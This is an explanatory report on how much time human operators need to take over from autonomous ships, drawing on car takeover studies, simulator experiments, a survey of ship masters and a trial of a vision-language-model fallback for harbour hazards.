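After looking up and resuming control, a driver can take 15 seconds or more to return to their normal level of attention to the road ahead. Takeover times measured only to the first movement of the wheel leave out most of this period.

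### People use the time they have

Liang and colleagues report from the 2019 meta-analysis that car drivers with a longer time budget generally take longer to resume control and also perform better. Gold and colleagues (2013), Dogan and colleagues (2021), Shahini and colleagues (2023) and Wu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in experiments, but Clark and Feng (2017) did not. The last column of the table subtracts the average takeover time from the time budget.

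| Experiment | Time budgets (s) | Average takeover times (s) | Time left (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 2.90, 4.11 |
| Dogan and colleagues | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 1.72, 5.20 |
| Shahini and colleagues | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 2.95, 5.55, 7.40 |
| Wu and colleagues | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 0.93, 4.02, 7.53, 11.92 |
| Clark and Feng | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 2.43, 5.59 |

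In Gold and colleagues' experiment, drivers given two more seconds took 0.79 seconds longer to respond, so they had more time to look and still had an extra 1.21 seconds to steer or brake. In all five experiments, a longer time budget left more time after the response, which helps to explain why slower takeovers can be better.

Observed takeover times therefore don't measure how long people need. A driver with three seconds may grab the wheel under pressure before checking the mirrors, and the resulting time is too short to be a safe basis for design. A driver with 15 seconds may choose to look around first because there is no rush, so the resulting time partly reflects that choice, and the driver could have responded sooner if necessary.

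Suppose a shipping company gives operators 60 seconds' warning in a simulator and finds that they take over after 30 on average, with good results. If it then cuts the warning to 30 seconds, it removes the half-minute in which those operators steered clear. Future operators will also be under pressure, so they will probably respond faster. A new test might show an average of 18 seconds, which would make 30 seem generous even if the operators understood less than before when they took control.

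A better experiment would vary the time budget and judge each one by what happens to the vessel. The required budget is the shortest one that lets nearly everyone reach an acceptable outcome, however long they take to press the button. Liang and colleagues propose such experiments, with budgets ranging from far too short to far too long and a measure that combines safety with the driver's own experience.

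The same dependence complicates the formal model, which treats T_MR and the response deadline, T_DL, as independent. If people respond more slowly when they have more time, extending T_DL will also increase T_MR. The condition that T_DL must exceed T_MR is still useful, because response times in the car experiments grew by much less than the time budget. But whoever measures T_MR has to state the deadline participants were given.

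### How much to add to the takeover time

Liang and colleagues express the time budget as a sum:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is extra time the designer adds so that the driver can complete the manoeuvre and a wrong prediction does no harm. In the experiments they compare, the recommended budgets leave an average buffer of 6.00 seconds after an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. In one experiment they describe, which tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds, drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a chosen rate.

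This ratio should not be applied to ships. A car's buffer is short because a car can brake or change lanes within a few seconds. A ship that needs three minutes to turn clear needs them whether the takeover took 20 seconds or ten minutes, so the buffer could be nine times the takeover time or less than a third of it. It makes more sense to calculate the manoeuvring time from the ship's handling and add a margin for the operator's slowness.

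Tanshi and Söffker, who also worked on the inland-vessel study, found that a time budget of seven seconds was too long for a car at 80 kilometres per hour but suitable between 100 and 130. A ship's automation would similarly have to time each request according to the ship's speed and distance to the hazard.

A longer budget does not help indefinitely. Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds, but takeover times stayed between roughly 2 and 3 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues' reading of the graphs. Wan and Wu considered 10 seconds acceptable. Liang and colleagues' inverted U is a qualitative curve and gives no threshold in seconds for when a budget becomes too long. They suggest that drivers given an unnecessarily long budget may mistake the request for a false alarm or find the takeover less pleasant. They expect outcomes to decline only moderately, because comfort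 and efficiency suffer more than safety. Preferences also vary, and in one experiment they cite, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

### Applying the car results to ships

How people use the time available probably carries over from cars to ships, since it depends little on the vehicle's controls. Like drivers, ship operators should take longer when they have more time, and some will be much slower than average. Heavy traffic should also slow them down. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016) that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, about a third longer. A phone conversation made much less difference. The NTNU results also suggest, though less firmly, that traffic slows takeovers.

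Takeover times measured in cars do not apply to ships. A driver usually has to deal with one obstacle ahead and can brake or steer around it, while a ship's operator may have to consider several vessels, work out who must give way, and choose a turn that does not create a new problem. Mistakes at sea also take longer to discover and correct, because the operator may wait a minute to see whether a turn is working, whereas a driver feels the car respond at once.

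Ships move more slowly than cars, which gives the operator more time to understand the situation but could also encourage delay. A driver can see the obstacle getting closer, but a ship's last chance to turn may pass while the other vessel is still a mile or two away. An operator who uses all the time that seems available could therefore act too late. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, drivers saw a countdown of the 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the car would stop driving itself. A similar countdown for a ship should end at the last moment for a safe manoeuvre, not at the predicted collision.

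Remote operators also have a less direct view than drivers. A driver who looks up from a phone sees the road from the same seat as before, but a remote operator has to find the right ship first and then piece together the situation from a chart, a camera picture and a set of numbers, as Kawashima and colleagues' participants did. An operator who has not looked at that ship for an hour may need longer than the 15 seconds or more that drivers' attention takes to recover.

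Car researchers have also studied the form of the request extensively. In an experiment by Yoon and colleagues (2019), also summarised by Liang and colleagues, drivers on the phone responded in 2.56 seconds to a visual alert and in 2.11 seconds to a visual alert with sound. Half a second can prevent a crash on a motorway but makes no practical difference to a cargo ship. Sound is still essential at sea, because an operator who is looking elsewhere may never notice a message on a screen.

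Takeover times from cars also exclude the time it takes to reach the controls. An operator who is asleep down the corridor may need longer to get to the desk than the entire takeover time measured in the car studies. If the operator is already at the desk, the car results suggest which conditions to test and how to judge the outcome.

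## Interventions that are mistaken, unnecessary or never made

Takeover time measures how quickly an operator took control, but not whether they should have. An operator may take over from a ship that was handling the situation well, or trust a plan they should have stopped.

### Four possible outcomes

| | Intervention needed | Intervention not needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator intervenes in time** | correct intervention | unnecessary intervention |
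| **Operator does not** | missed intervention | ship rightly left alone |

Missed interventions, including those that come too late, can end in a collision. Unnecessary ones are also risky because they take the operator's attention away from other ships and may replace the autonomous ship's manoeuvre with a worse one.

Researchers usually measure the two errors with a pair of rates:

sensitivity = correct interventions ÷ all cases that needed one

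specificity = ships rightly left alone ÷ all cases that needed no intervention

A test that counts only missed interventions would give top marks to an operator who always takes over, because that operator's sensitivity is 100 percent, even though their specificity is zero. An operator who never takes over has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100 percent.

Earlier requests give the operator more time to find the flaw in a bad plan, so they should reduce missed interventions. But they also include more false alarms and can mislead the operator. Ten minutes ahead, a crossing ferry that is about to turn into port may look like a threat, and the operator may intervene unnecessarily. More time can also reduce both missed and unnecessary interventions if the operator uses it to understand the traffic, so the effect has to be measured.

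### Seven students and eight encounters

Researchers in Norway tested this kind of supervision in a full-size simulator of a ship's bridge (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023, *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*). The participants were seven final-year deck officer students, all with at least two years' experience at sea. The researchers told them to imagine that they were in a remote operations centre, in charge of eight ships, and knew where each ship was but not what it was facing. When a ship needed a navigator to check its plan, it would flag this and the participant would go to the bridge.

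Two of the three authors published an analysis of the interventions in 2024. The participants, scenarios and simulator type match, so the two accounts almost certainly describe the same sessions.

The simulated ship was an 80-metre container vessel crossing a ferry route in Storfjorden, a fjord three to four nautical miles wide. The researchers took eight difficult encounters from records of 1,010 real ferry crossings there. Every participant faced all eight in random order, for a total of 56 trials.

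An electronic chart on the bridge showed the original route and the system's proposed detour. In some encounters, the system proposed holding course and speed because the other ship had to give way. The autopilot would start the manoeuvre one to two minutes after the notification unless the participant took over. The researchers chose this interval as a compromise between giving people time to assess the situation and keeping the system's prediction accurate.

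An experienced navigator had drawn up the eight plans beforehand, and no collision avoidance software was running. The participants did not know this. Three independent experts assessed the plans, four of which were poor. The participants were supposed to intervene if and only if it was necessary. In one encounter, the ship had to give way to a ferry on its starboard side, while a ferry on its port side had to keep clear of it. The plan was to pass behind the starboard ferry, as the rules require, so the right decision was not to intervene.

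Half of the 56 trials needed an intervention and half did not. The number of unnecessary interventions happened to equal the number of necessary ones that participants missed, so sensitivity, specificity and overall accuracy were all equal.

That figure was at most 75 percent. Five participants intervened unnecessarily in one scenario. Another unnecessary two interventions, at least, came in other scenarios from a participant who intervened in seven of the eight. There were therefore at least seven errors of each kind, or at least one in four of the trials in which each was possible, compared with the one in two expected from tossing a coin.

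The participants differed greatly in how often they intervened. One intervened seven times, catching all four poor plans but also rejecting three of the four good ones. Another intervened only twice and so missed at least two poor plans. A company that tested only one of them would get a very misleading idea of how well people can supervise its ships.

The encounter mattered just as much. In one encounter, all seven participants were right to intervene. In the one where five intervened needlessly, a ferry with the right to hold its course gave way to a larger cruise ship, which made the traffic harder to read. Two of those five interventions brought the ships dangerously close together. In interviews afterwards, the participants were unaware of this and thought they had handled the situation well.

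Several participants who took over unnecessarily had no objection to the plan but wanted to carry out the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting for the autopilot to start it. The shortest time to an intervention was 15 seconds. A longer interval before the automatic manoeuvre could therefore lead to more of these takeovers. A button for approving the plan and starting it at once might prevent most of them.

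### What the error rates would mean in service

The experiment used far more bad plans than a company could accept from a working ship. To see why this matters, suppose that 1 plan in 20 is poor (an invented rate) and that the operator has a sensitivity and specificity of 75 percent, the best that the results allow for the group as a whole.

| Out of 800 plans | Operator intervenes | Operator does not |
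|---|---|---|
| 40 poor plans | 30 | 10 |
| 760 good plans | 190 | 570 |

The operator stops 30 poor plans but also overrides 190 good ones, so 86 percent of the interventions are unnecessary. If more than about one in six of the unnecessary interventions created a danger as serious as a poor plan, the supervision would do more harm than good. Two of the five unnecessary interventions in the fjord encounter created such a danger.

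Real operators would probably intervene less often after seeing hundreds of good plans, which would spare many of the 190 but let more of the 40 through. The calculation also treats all poor plans as equally serious. According to Madsen and colleagues, none of the poor plans in the experiment would have caused a collision, although better manoeuvres were available. People might be better at spotting a disastrous plan.

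The researchers stress that they had few participants and few scenarios, that most of a voyage is much easier than the encounters they chose, and that the participants had never worked with the system before. They think user tests can support the approval of such a system but should not be sufficient for it. Another reason for caution is that their method of defining the right answer leaves out any encounter on which the experts disagree about whether to intervene, but an operator at sea has to deal with those too.

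### Does it help to explain the plan?

Five of the seven students found the system's reasoning much harder to follow when the system had to consider more than one ship. In one encounter, two ships approached from starboard, and the system planned to pass behind the nearer ship and only then turn to port, to leave more room for the other. The students thought it planned to turn to port and pass in front of both.

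All seven participants wanted to fast-forward the situation to see how the manoeuvre would turn out. Four wanted to know which collision rule the system was applying, and three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account. Marking the ships would be especially useful for catching errors, because the operator could see if the plan ignored one.

The students who said they understood the system's reasoning best were no more accurate in their interventions than the others. With seven participants, only a strong relationship would have been visible, but the result is a reason to be cautious about relying on operators' confidence in their own understanding.

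Displays that show more of the system's reasoning have also had mixed results. Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, added labels, diagrams and simulations to the display and tested them on nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the additions that helped them see what would happen next, but the additions did not improve every level of situation awareness. The researchers also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making, so a convincing display may make it easier to accept the system's decisions.

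Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tried explanations that compare the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative, such as a turn the other way. Their planning software gives each possible manoeuvre penalty points for factors such as collision risk, rule breaches, and departures from the planned course and speed, then chooses the one with the lowest total. The explanation names the criterion on which the chosen manoeuvre beats the alternative by the widest margin, such as passing distance from the other vessel.

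Four experienced officers watched videos of four encounters and accepted or declined each proposal. All four accepted both proposals involving a single other vessel. In an encounter with two vessels coming head-on, three declined because they wanted to talk to the other vessels and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from a collision rule. In the remaining encounter, one declined.

Jose and colleagues did not score these decisions as right or wrong, and the head-on case shows how hard that would be. The software's plan may have been sound given the information it had, but the officers could also make a radio call, which the software could not. Experts might therefore disagree about whether the intervention was necessary, depending on whether they considered the radio call or only the manoeuvre.

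The officers rated the explanations as useful, but their answers suggested that reading them added to the workload. One officer hardly looked at them in the first encounter because the track on the chart was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could speed up reactions when several ships were involved. The test could not show whether they did, because the officers could pause and rewind the videos.

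The explanations are also one-sided, mentioning only the criteria on which the chosen manoeuvre is better than the alternative. This helps an operator understand a good plan but does little to help them recognise a bad one. An operator deciding whether to intervene would benefit more from hearing the strongest point against the plan.

### When the automation doesn't know it is failing

In both experiments, the system had the positions of the other ships and called for attention before it acted. A failure that the automation does not detect is more dangerous, because no request comes. A misdiagnosis can also do harm. Porathe points out in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* that the operator will lose time over a display with the wrong information.

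Some of these failures come from the collision regulations, which Zhang and colleagues note use terms such as "safe distance" without giving numbers. Programmers have to choose the numbers, and the software will treat a pass at the programmed distance as a success and detect no problem, even if the other ship's crew thinks it was recklessly close.

The NTNU ferry experiment showed that operators with several vessels and little time easily miss failures that come without a warning. They need a sign to look for, and a departure from the planned route could be one.

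The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* describes a project on whether people in an onshore centre could detect and diagnose a hazardous deviation early enough to act on it. The project defined the conditions in which a centre would monitor autonomous ships near the coast, and checked that definition in simulators and in real conditions. It then explored how operators could use their wider view of the area to recognise an erroneous deviation.

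Software can detect a deviation fairly easily by comparing the ship's position with its route. Working out the reason is harder, because autonomous ships are designed to leave their route when they meet a hazard. A ship that suddenly turns north may be avoiding a fishing boat that the operator has not seen, or it may be reacting to a false radar echo and heading for shallow water. If the operator cancels the turn in the first case, the ship may hit the boat. To tell the cases apart, the operator needs information from outside the ship's own sensors, such as shore radar or a call from another vessel.

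Monitoring deviations can reveal when a ship does something wrong, but not when it fails to act. A ship that fails to detect a boat ahead stays on its route, so the display shows no deviation.

The project page describes the work as having "demonstrated and validated" how operators can detect and diagnose deviations in time. The only results it lists are a safety concept for the centre and the ship, tools and scenarios for studying the centre's role, and concerns raised in trials with maritime practitioners. It gives no detection rate or response time, so these results cannot show that operators will usually succeed.

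One concern is that people may unfairly blame operators when the automation breaks down, even though the operators had no meaningful influence on what happened. Someone who had ten seconds to diagnose an unexplained turn would be in that position. Another concern is how a centre can reliably use information from sources it cannot trust, such as members of the public. A call from a yacht may be the only sign that a ship has not seen it, but the caller could be mistaken or malicious. The project also asked how people could contribute their insight to the software's reasoning without taking full control of the ship.

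### A ranking based on expert opinion

Few autonomous ships are in service, so researchers have little data on how often their operators make each kind of mistake. *Human errors analysis for remotely controlled ships during collision avoidance* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead relies on expert judgement about ships that people ashore control while a small crew remains on board.

The team used Chinese accident reports to identify nine tasks that crews perform to avoid a collision, from watching the traffic to checking the result of a manoeuvre. They sorted the tasks into perception, decision and execution. Seven academics and three ships' officers, one of them a captain with 15 years at sea, then discussed how each task could go wrong on a remotely controlled ship.

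Zhou and colleagues also distinguish four ways in which people and the system may interact in an encounter:

- The system detects the other ship and raises the alarm, but the operator does not adopt its solution.
- The system raises the alarm but has no solution to offer.
- The system fails to detect the other ship, or its alarm fails, and the operator has to take over the monitoring and intervene.
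- The operator takes over, finds the situation too complex and passes control to the crew on board.

The last of these involves a second handover, so the time budget has to cover two people getting ready, one after the other. The list leaves out accepting a poor solution, which was one of the two operator errors in the fjord experiment.

To rank the errors, Zhou and colleagues started from a standard engineering method that rates each failure by how often it occurs, how serious it is and how hard it is to detect, then multiplies the three ratings. The product can be misleading because, on a scale of 1 to 5, a frequent but trivial error (5 × 1 × 4) gets the same 20 points as a rare but disastrous one (1 × 5 × 4). They therefore replaced the multiplication with a Bayesian network that accepts verbal ratings and includes the experts' uncertainty in the result.

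The researchers conclude that poor coordination between people and computers at the decision stage is a key factor, and that designers of remote operations centres should prioritise clearer interfaces. This agrees with the fjord experiment, in which participants could see the traffic and the plan but misjudged whether to intervene. However, the ranking is based on what ten people expect. The researchers did not observe any operators making these errors, and their sensitivity analysis tests whether the model responds sensibly to changes in its inputs, not whether the inputs are true. The ranking is a reasonable guide to what to test next, but it provides no error rates for a safety calculation.

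### Should the operator always be able to overrule the ship?

Regulators have tended to protect operators' power to intervene, although a designer could restrict it if operators sometimes make matters worse. Christensen and colleagues report that the IMO's 2024 draft of the MASS Code required navigation systems to allow an override at all times, so that a person could take control immediately. The Code adopted in 2026 also gives the master the power to intervene.

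The main reason for an unrestricted veto is that designers cannot foresee everything. Porathe's example is the *Viking Sky*, which an automatic safety function brought within ten minutes and one ship's length of running aground. He adds that removing people from a system removes both their mistakes and their ability to rescue a situation with an ingenious solution, and that it is not obvious which effect is larger.

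Porathe's earlier paper, on decision support, also makes much of the case for a limit. He thinks operators should make decisions that play out over one to ten minutes. When only a split second remains, the automation must take full responsibility. He cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, and the automation abruptly handed control to a fairly inexperienced pilot, who faced confusing displays. To avoid this at sea, he suggests the ship could already be carrying out its own plan when the operator arrives.

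He also mentions accidents in which the officer on watch was asleep or drunk while the ship's navigation equipment had enough information to show that the ship was heading for a shoal. He asks whether the system should be able to stop the human in such cases, and leaves the question open.

A stronger argument for a limit is that a late change of plan can be worse than either plan carried out from the start. For example, two ships are meeting head-on at 14 knots each. The autonomous ship starts turning to starboard when they are 2 nautical miles apart, about 4.3 minutes before they would meet. If it needs three minutes to get clear, it has begun in time. Two minutes later, an operator takes over and turns to port instead. Only about 2.3 minutes remain, too little for any new manoeuvre, and the ship must first undo the turn it has already made. The collision rules also require both ships to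 turn to starboard in this situation, so the other ship is probably moving to the side the operator has just chosen.

A lock that makes the ship refuse new commands after a certain point is sensible only if the software's picture of the traffic is correct. If the software has missed a third vessel, the operator's late turn may be the only thing that can prevent a collision, but the software could not distinguish that turn from a mistaken override and would block both.

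It therefore seems better to keep the override available and make mistaken overrides less likely. Besides a countdown to the last safe manoeuvre, the display could show which alternatives are still feasible. In Porathe's sketch for a collision encounter, the ship's chosen track is a solid green line, other tracks that comply with the rules are dashed green lines, and tracks that break them are yellow or red. In the head-on example, the port turn would be red, and a sharper turn to starboard might still be green.

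The colours are only as reliable as the software's picture of the traffic. If the software misses a vessel that the operator knows about, the operator needs a quick way to add it to the chart so that the ship can recalculate its options. This would be a practical way for humans to contribute as the York project called for, and when there is enough time, the operator might not have to steer at all.

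## What ship masters report about being called to the bridge

Participants in the simulator experiments were at or near the controls, and most knew that a test was coming. A ship's master called to the bridge from a cabin has neither advantage. Wróbel and colleagues, at Gdynia Maritime University in Poland, used such calls as a stand-in for an autonomous ship's calls to an operator. They argue that a manned ship already runs by itself from the master's point of view, because junior officers navigate it for hours until one of them needs help. The master then has to find out what is wrong and how urgent it is before deciding what to do.

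*Notify Master when appropriate*, an assessment sheet for student officers, requires them to call the master when they meet or expect poor visibility, when the traffic worries them, and when they doubt what another vessel intends. These triggers resemble the limits in a ship with constrained autonomy, except that an officer's worry about traffic doesn't have to be defined in miles and minutes.

### The questionnaire and the answers

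The team wrote an online questionnaire with the help of experienced masters and other officers. It sent invitations through shipping companies and seafarers' associations, with a request to pass them on. Forty-seven masters replied, all men, and 37 answered every question. Officers had called 38 of the 47 to the bridge in an emergency, about 11 times each on average.

The masters estimated how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. They then recalled their most recent emergency call and their most stressful one, and estimated how much time had been available to avert the danger.

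| Type of call | Average time to arrive and understand | Average time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Routine calls in general | 6.1 minutes | |
| Emergencies in general | 2.9 minutes | |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

These times run until the master is ready to decide, so they are a closer equivalent of the formal model's maximum response time than the time to a button press in the ferry simulator. According to one sentence in the paper's discussion, they exclude the journey to the bridge, but this contradicts both the question the masters were asked and the paper's own account of the results.

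On average, the masters had about seven minutes left to act in their most recent emergency and five in their most stressful one. Either would have been enough for a ship that needs three minutes to turn clear. But the averages don't show how many masters came too late. If two calls in ten left 2 minutes and the other eight left 9.6, the average would still be 8.1 minutes, and a master who needed 3.1 minutes would have been too late for two of the ten.

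Wróbel and colleagues suspect that some calls came late. Masters named collision avoidance most often as the reason for their most stressful call, although they must have resolved many such encounters before. Fire also came up as a reason, though nobody had mentioned it when listing the usual reasons for a call. A designer who asks seafarers which situations need a person could easily miss the rare and dangerous ones in the same way.

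The masters took about as long in the most stressful emergency as in the most recent one, although they had two minutes less. The paper's inference is that masters hurry to the bridge regardless and judge the urgency when they get there. This fits the two emergencies but not the general estimates, in which a routine call takes twice as long. Presumably the master can often tell from the call whether to hurry. A takeover request has to make that equally clear, because a ship at 18 knots would travel almost another nautical mile if the operator took 6.1 minutes instead of 2.9.

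Experience had almost no correlation with the time masters reported needing (−0.007, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). With 47 respondents, the true correlation could be between about −0.29 and 0.28, so experience may still have a moderate effect. All the respondents were qualified masters, and a novice might well be slower.

All these times are estimates from memory, and a frightening few minutes can seem longer or shorter than they were. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that 47 masters are very few when the world has more than 50,000 ships. A bigger problem is that the masters volunteered, so those with a dramatic story may have been keener to reply, while those who once arrived too late may have preferred not to.

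### Why three minutes is not a guarantee

The slowest answer was 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Nine of the 47 masters said they needed 5 minutes in an emergency. Eight had last served on container ships, so the authors calculate how far such a ship travels in that time at 18 knots:

18 nautical miles per hour × 5/60 hours = 1.5 nautical miles

If another ship approaches head-on at the same speed, the distance between them shrinks by 3 nautical miles before the master is ready to make any decision.

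If a designer set the maximum response time at the average of 2.9 minutes, at least ten of the 47 masters, or more than one in five, would be late by their own estimate. A limit of 5 minutes would still be too short for the slowest. A limit of 10 minutes would cover everyone who replied, but even if the respondents had been a random sample, about 6 percent of all masters could be slower than that.

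The real spread is probably wider, because each master gave a single figure for emergencies in general. Someone who usually needs three minutes may once have needed twelve after sleeping through the first call. A guaranteed period has to be long enough for quick masters on bad days as well as for slow masters. In the earlier example of two ships meeting head-on, the operator had 8.6 minutes. The average master would have more than five minutes to spare, but the slowest would be ready nearly a minute and a half after the last safe turn.

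The answers lend some support to Fjørtoft and Rødseth's rough estimate of under 10 minutes for an operator who has to come from elsewhere. They don't test the 20 minutes that Rødseth and colleagues allow for a sleeping crew, because the paper doesn't separate the calls that woke the master from the others.

Ships already carry an alarm that calls someone else if the officer on the bridge is slow to respond. IMO's *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002) describe a timer, set to between 3 and 12 minutes, that the officer must reset to show that they are alert. If the timer runs out, a light flashes, and 15 seconds later an alarm sounds on the bridge. After another 15 seconds, an alarm loud enough to wake a sleeper sounds where the master or back-up officer is. Other crew members hear it 90 seconds after that. On larger ships, the installer can extend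 this last interval to 3 minutes to give the master time to reach the bridge.

The longer interval is close to the masters' average of 2.9 minutes, but it allows only for getting to the bridge, while the masters' figure also includes understanding the situation. Calling a second person protects against a master who never comes, but if that person hears the alarm after 3 minutes and needs 2.9 to get ready, nobody is ready to take over for 5.9 minutes. Designers of takeover requests could also copy the rule that the crew can cancel the alarm only from the bridge, which prevents anyone from silencing it in bed and going back to sleep.

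### A colleague's briefing and the bridge alarms

For each of the two emergencies, the masters also rated how well the officer had handed over and how much the bridge's alarms and messages had helped. These are the ratings for the most stressful calls.

| Rating | Officer's handover | Bridge alarms and messages |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 27 | 18 |
| Partly effective | 9 | 8 |
| Ineffective | 1 | 11 |

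The most recent calls show a similar difference. Thirty-two masters found the officer's handover effective and five found it partly effective, while nine said the alarms had not helped them understand the situation. Wróbel and colleagues conclude that designers may need to rethink the alarms, especially for autonomous ships, where the person taking over can at first rely only on the automation.

The comparison puts machines at a slight disadvantage, because today's alarms mostly draw a watching officer's attention to one fault or one vessel and were never meant to brief someone who has just arrived on the bridge. A display designed for briefing, such as the one Porathe proposes, might do much better, though the survey can't show how much.

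A new kind of request would have to compete with existing alarms for officers' attention. *The Impact of Bridge Alerts on Navigating Officers* (2019), which tested experienced officers in a simulator, found that alerts led an officer to carry out 64 actions in an average watch, taking a total of 22.4 minutes. According to jura.lt's *Constant Bridge warnings create 'alarm fatigue,' survey reveals*, 45 percent of seafarers surveyed agreed that crews often silence frequent alarms. Among third officers, 60 percent agreed.

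An officer can also tell the master things that an alarm does not, such as what the other ship's crew said on the radio or which manoeuvre has already failed. South African watchkeeping rules, published by acts.co.za, keep the officer responsible after the master enters the wheelhouse, until the master has expressly taken over and both of them understand this. Software can record that a remote operator has pressed the takeover button, but it cannot easily check whether the operator understands the situation.

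Embarrassment can delay a human officer's call for help. American Club's *Too Busy To Ask For Help*, a case study from a ship insurer, describes a young third mate who was overwhelmed by heavy traffic but reluctant to call the captain. The ship strayed into the lane for inbound vessels and hit one of them. The investigators concluded that he should have called well before the collision. An automated system does not have this problem, but it will call just as late if it does not detect that it is in difficulty.

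Yildiz, Constapel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Risk Assessment of a Periodically Unattended Bridge*, estimated that a handover from machine to officer on the German B0 | BZERO ship would fail about 4.8 percent of the time, the highest rate among the ten most probable failures they list. They put the failure rate of the alarm at 0.1 percent, so by their estimates the alarm nearly always works and the problems arise after it sounds. The software estimates rest on preliminary tests and expert opinion, and the other failure rates come from earlier literature. These figures indicate where to look for problems but can't replace a count of failed takeovers.

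Even with this weak point, Yildiz and colleagues expect the unattended bridge to be safer overall, because a collision requires both the automation and the crew to fail. They estimate that the combined probability of a collision after a blackout or machinery failure is about 40 percent lower than on a conventional bridge. But for blackouts alone, it is about three times higher, because the system loses power along with the ship and cannot warn the crew in time, whereas an officer on the bridge can still send someone to wake the master.

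### From the master's cabin to a desk ashore

A remote operator who is already at the controls should respond faster than a master who has to walk to the bridge. The survey does not measure how much faster, because the masters gave one figure for walking and understanding the situation together. If the walk takes 90 seconds, the shorter of the two intervals in the watch alarm standard, 84 of the average 174 seconds remain for understanding. An operator at the desk would then need longer than the minute that Rødseth and Wennersberg consider sufficient. If the walk takes 150 seconds, 24 seconds remain, which is close to the 20 seconds or more that researchers measured for inland vessels.

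An operator ashore, however, gets no briefing from a colleague and does not know the ship as well as the master does. The master has been living on board, knows the cargo and the plans for the voyage, and can feel the ship roll and hear the engines on the way to the bridge. The officer on the B0 | BZERO ship is also on board but has no colleague on the bridge to brief them.

The masters were also used to navigating. Hochgeschurz and colleagues warn that officers' skills will fade if automation does nearly all the routine work. They suggest that planned takeovers, for example before the ship enters shallow water, could keep officers in practice. A future operator who has mostly watched screens may need longer than a master to understand the same encounter.

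Three minutes is therefore not a safe upper or lower limit for an operator ashore. Christensen and colleagues cite the survey as a further reason for the ship to gain time for its operator. The survey is precise enough for that argument, which relies only on the finding that people who come from elsewhere take minutes to respond.

A project described in MARIN's *Alert* may produce better figures. The Dutch research institute planned to start the three-year project in spring 2026, with the aim of allowing crews to leave the bridge unattended for limited periods. The partners intend to work out which conditions should trigger a call and what the returning officer needs to see, taking into account the time it takes to regain awareness of the situation. They will test the alerts in simulators and ask crews on working ships for comments. If they also log when each alert sounds, when the officer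 reaches the bridge and when the officer first acts correctly, they could measure the time taken to reach the bridge separately from the time then taken to work out what to do, which is not possible from the masters' recollections.

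## Sea trials, working ships and the rules

Engineers have begun on-water tests of ways a vessel could keep itself safe until an operator is ready to take over, and a few working vessels already pass control between ship and shore. Since July 2026, governments have had an international code they can apply to such ships.

### A fallback that interprets what the camera sees

Ordinary collision avoidance software works with the positions and speeds of objects. It can steer around a buoy, but it doesn't know that a certain flag on the buoy means there are divers in the water. Christensen and colleagues designed their vision-language fallback for hazards like this, where the right response depends on what something means. It works in four steps:

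1. After an alert, the system takes one picture from the forward camera, and a separate program marks which parts of it are water.
2. The system draws straight paths ahead of the vessel and discards any that leave the water or come within 40 pixels of anything else. It numbers up to 15 of the rest. Number 0 means holding position.
3. The model receives the picture with the numbered paths drawn on it. It replies with what it sees, what that implies and what to do, in at most 15 words each, and picks a number.
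4. The vessel follows that path at 1 knot until the operator takes control or the alert clears.

The model can only choose from the list, which limits the damage from a bad answer. If it doesn't reply, replies in the wrong format or has no paths to choose from, the vessel holds its position and notifies the remote operations centre. The 40-pixel margin is crude, since it represents a much shorter distance close to the vessel than far away. The system also chooses a path only once, so the choice isn't updated if a diver surfaces on that path ten seconds later.

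The operator can use the joystick at any time, but the automation lets go gradually. The system combines the two commands as follows:

force = (1 − α) × automation's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator's command

When the operator moves the joystick, α starts to rise from 0 to 1. At first, the automation's command has full weight and the operator's has half. If the two commands are equal and opposite, they cancel out when α reaches one third, and until then the vessel would still move in the direction the automation commands. The researchers wanted the handover to be smooth and the automation to resume if the signal failed partway through. At 1 knot the delay hardly matters, but on a faster vessel it would have to count as part of the takeover time.

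### Forty harbour scenes

The team tested the models on 40 pictures taken from milliAmpere1, a five-metre research vessel, in a sheltered harbour. Ten showed a diver's flag and ten showed a person in the water. The team used AI to add a fire to another ten and warning signs to the last ten, because many such situations would be dangerous or impractical to stage.

They first scored how well each model understood the scene. Recognising the hazard counted for half the score, explaining why it mattered for a quarter, and proposing a sensible response for a quarter. GPT-5 with low reasoning, one of the models under test, marked the answers by comparing them with descriptions written by people. It was not told which company's model had produced each answer.

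| Model | Average response time | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 seconds | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.1 seconds | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 30.0 seconds | 0.87 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.2 seconds | 0.87 |

These are 2025 models, and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the scores say little about what such software can do now.

Choosing a path was harder for the models than describing the scene. At least 11 people looked at each picture and marked the options they found acceptable and the one they thought best. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of the people accepted it, and up to three could count as best. The researchers ran each model three times per picture and used the majority answer.

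| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the best choices | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
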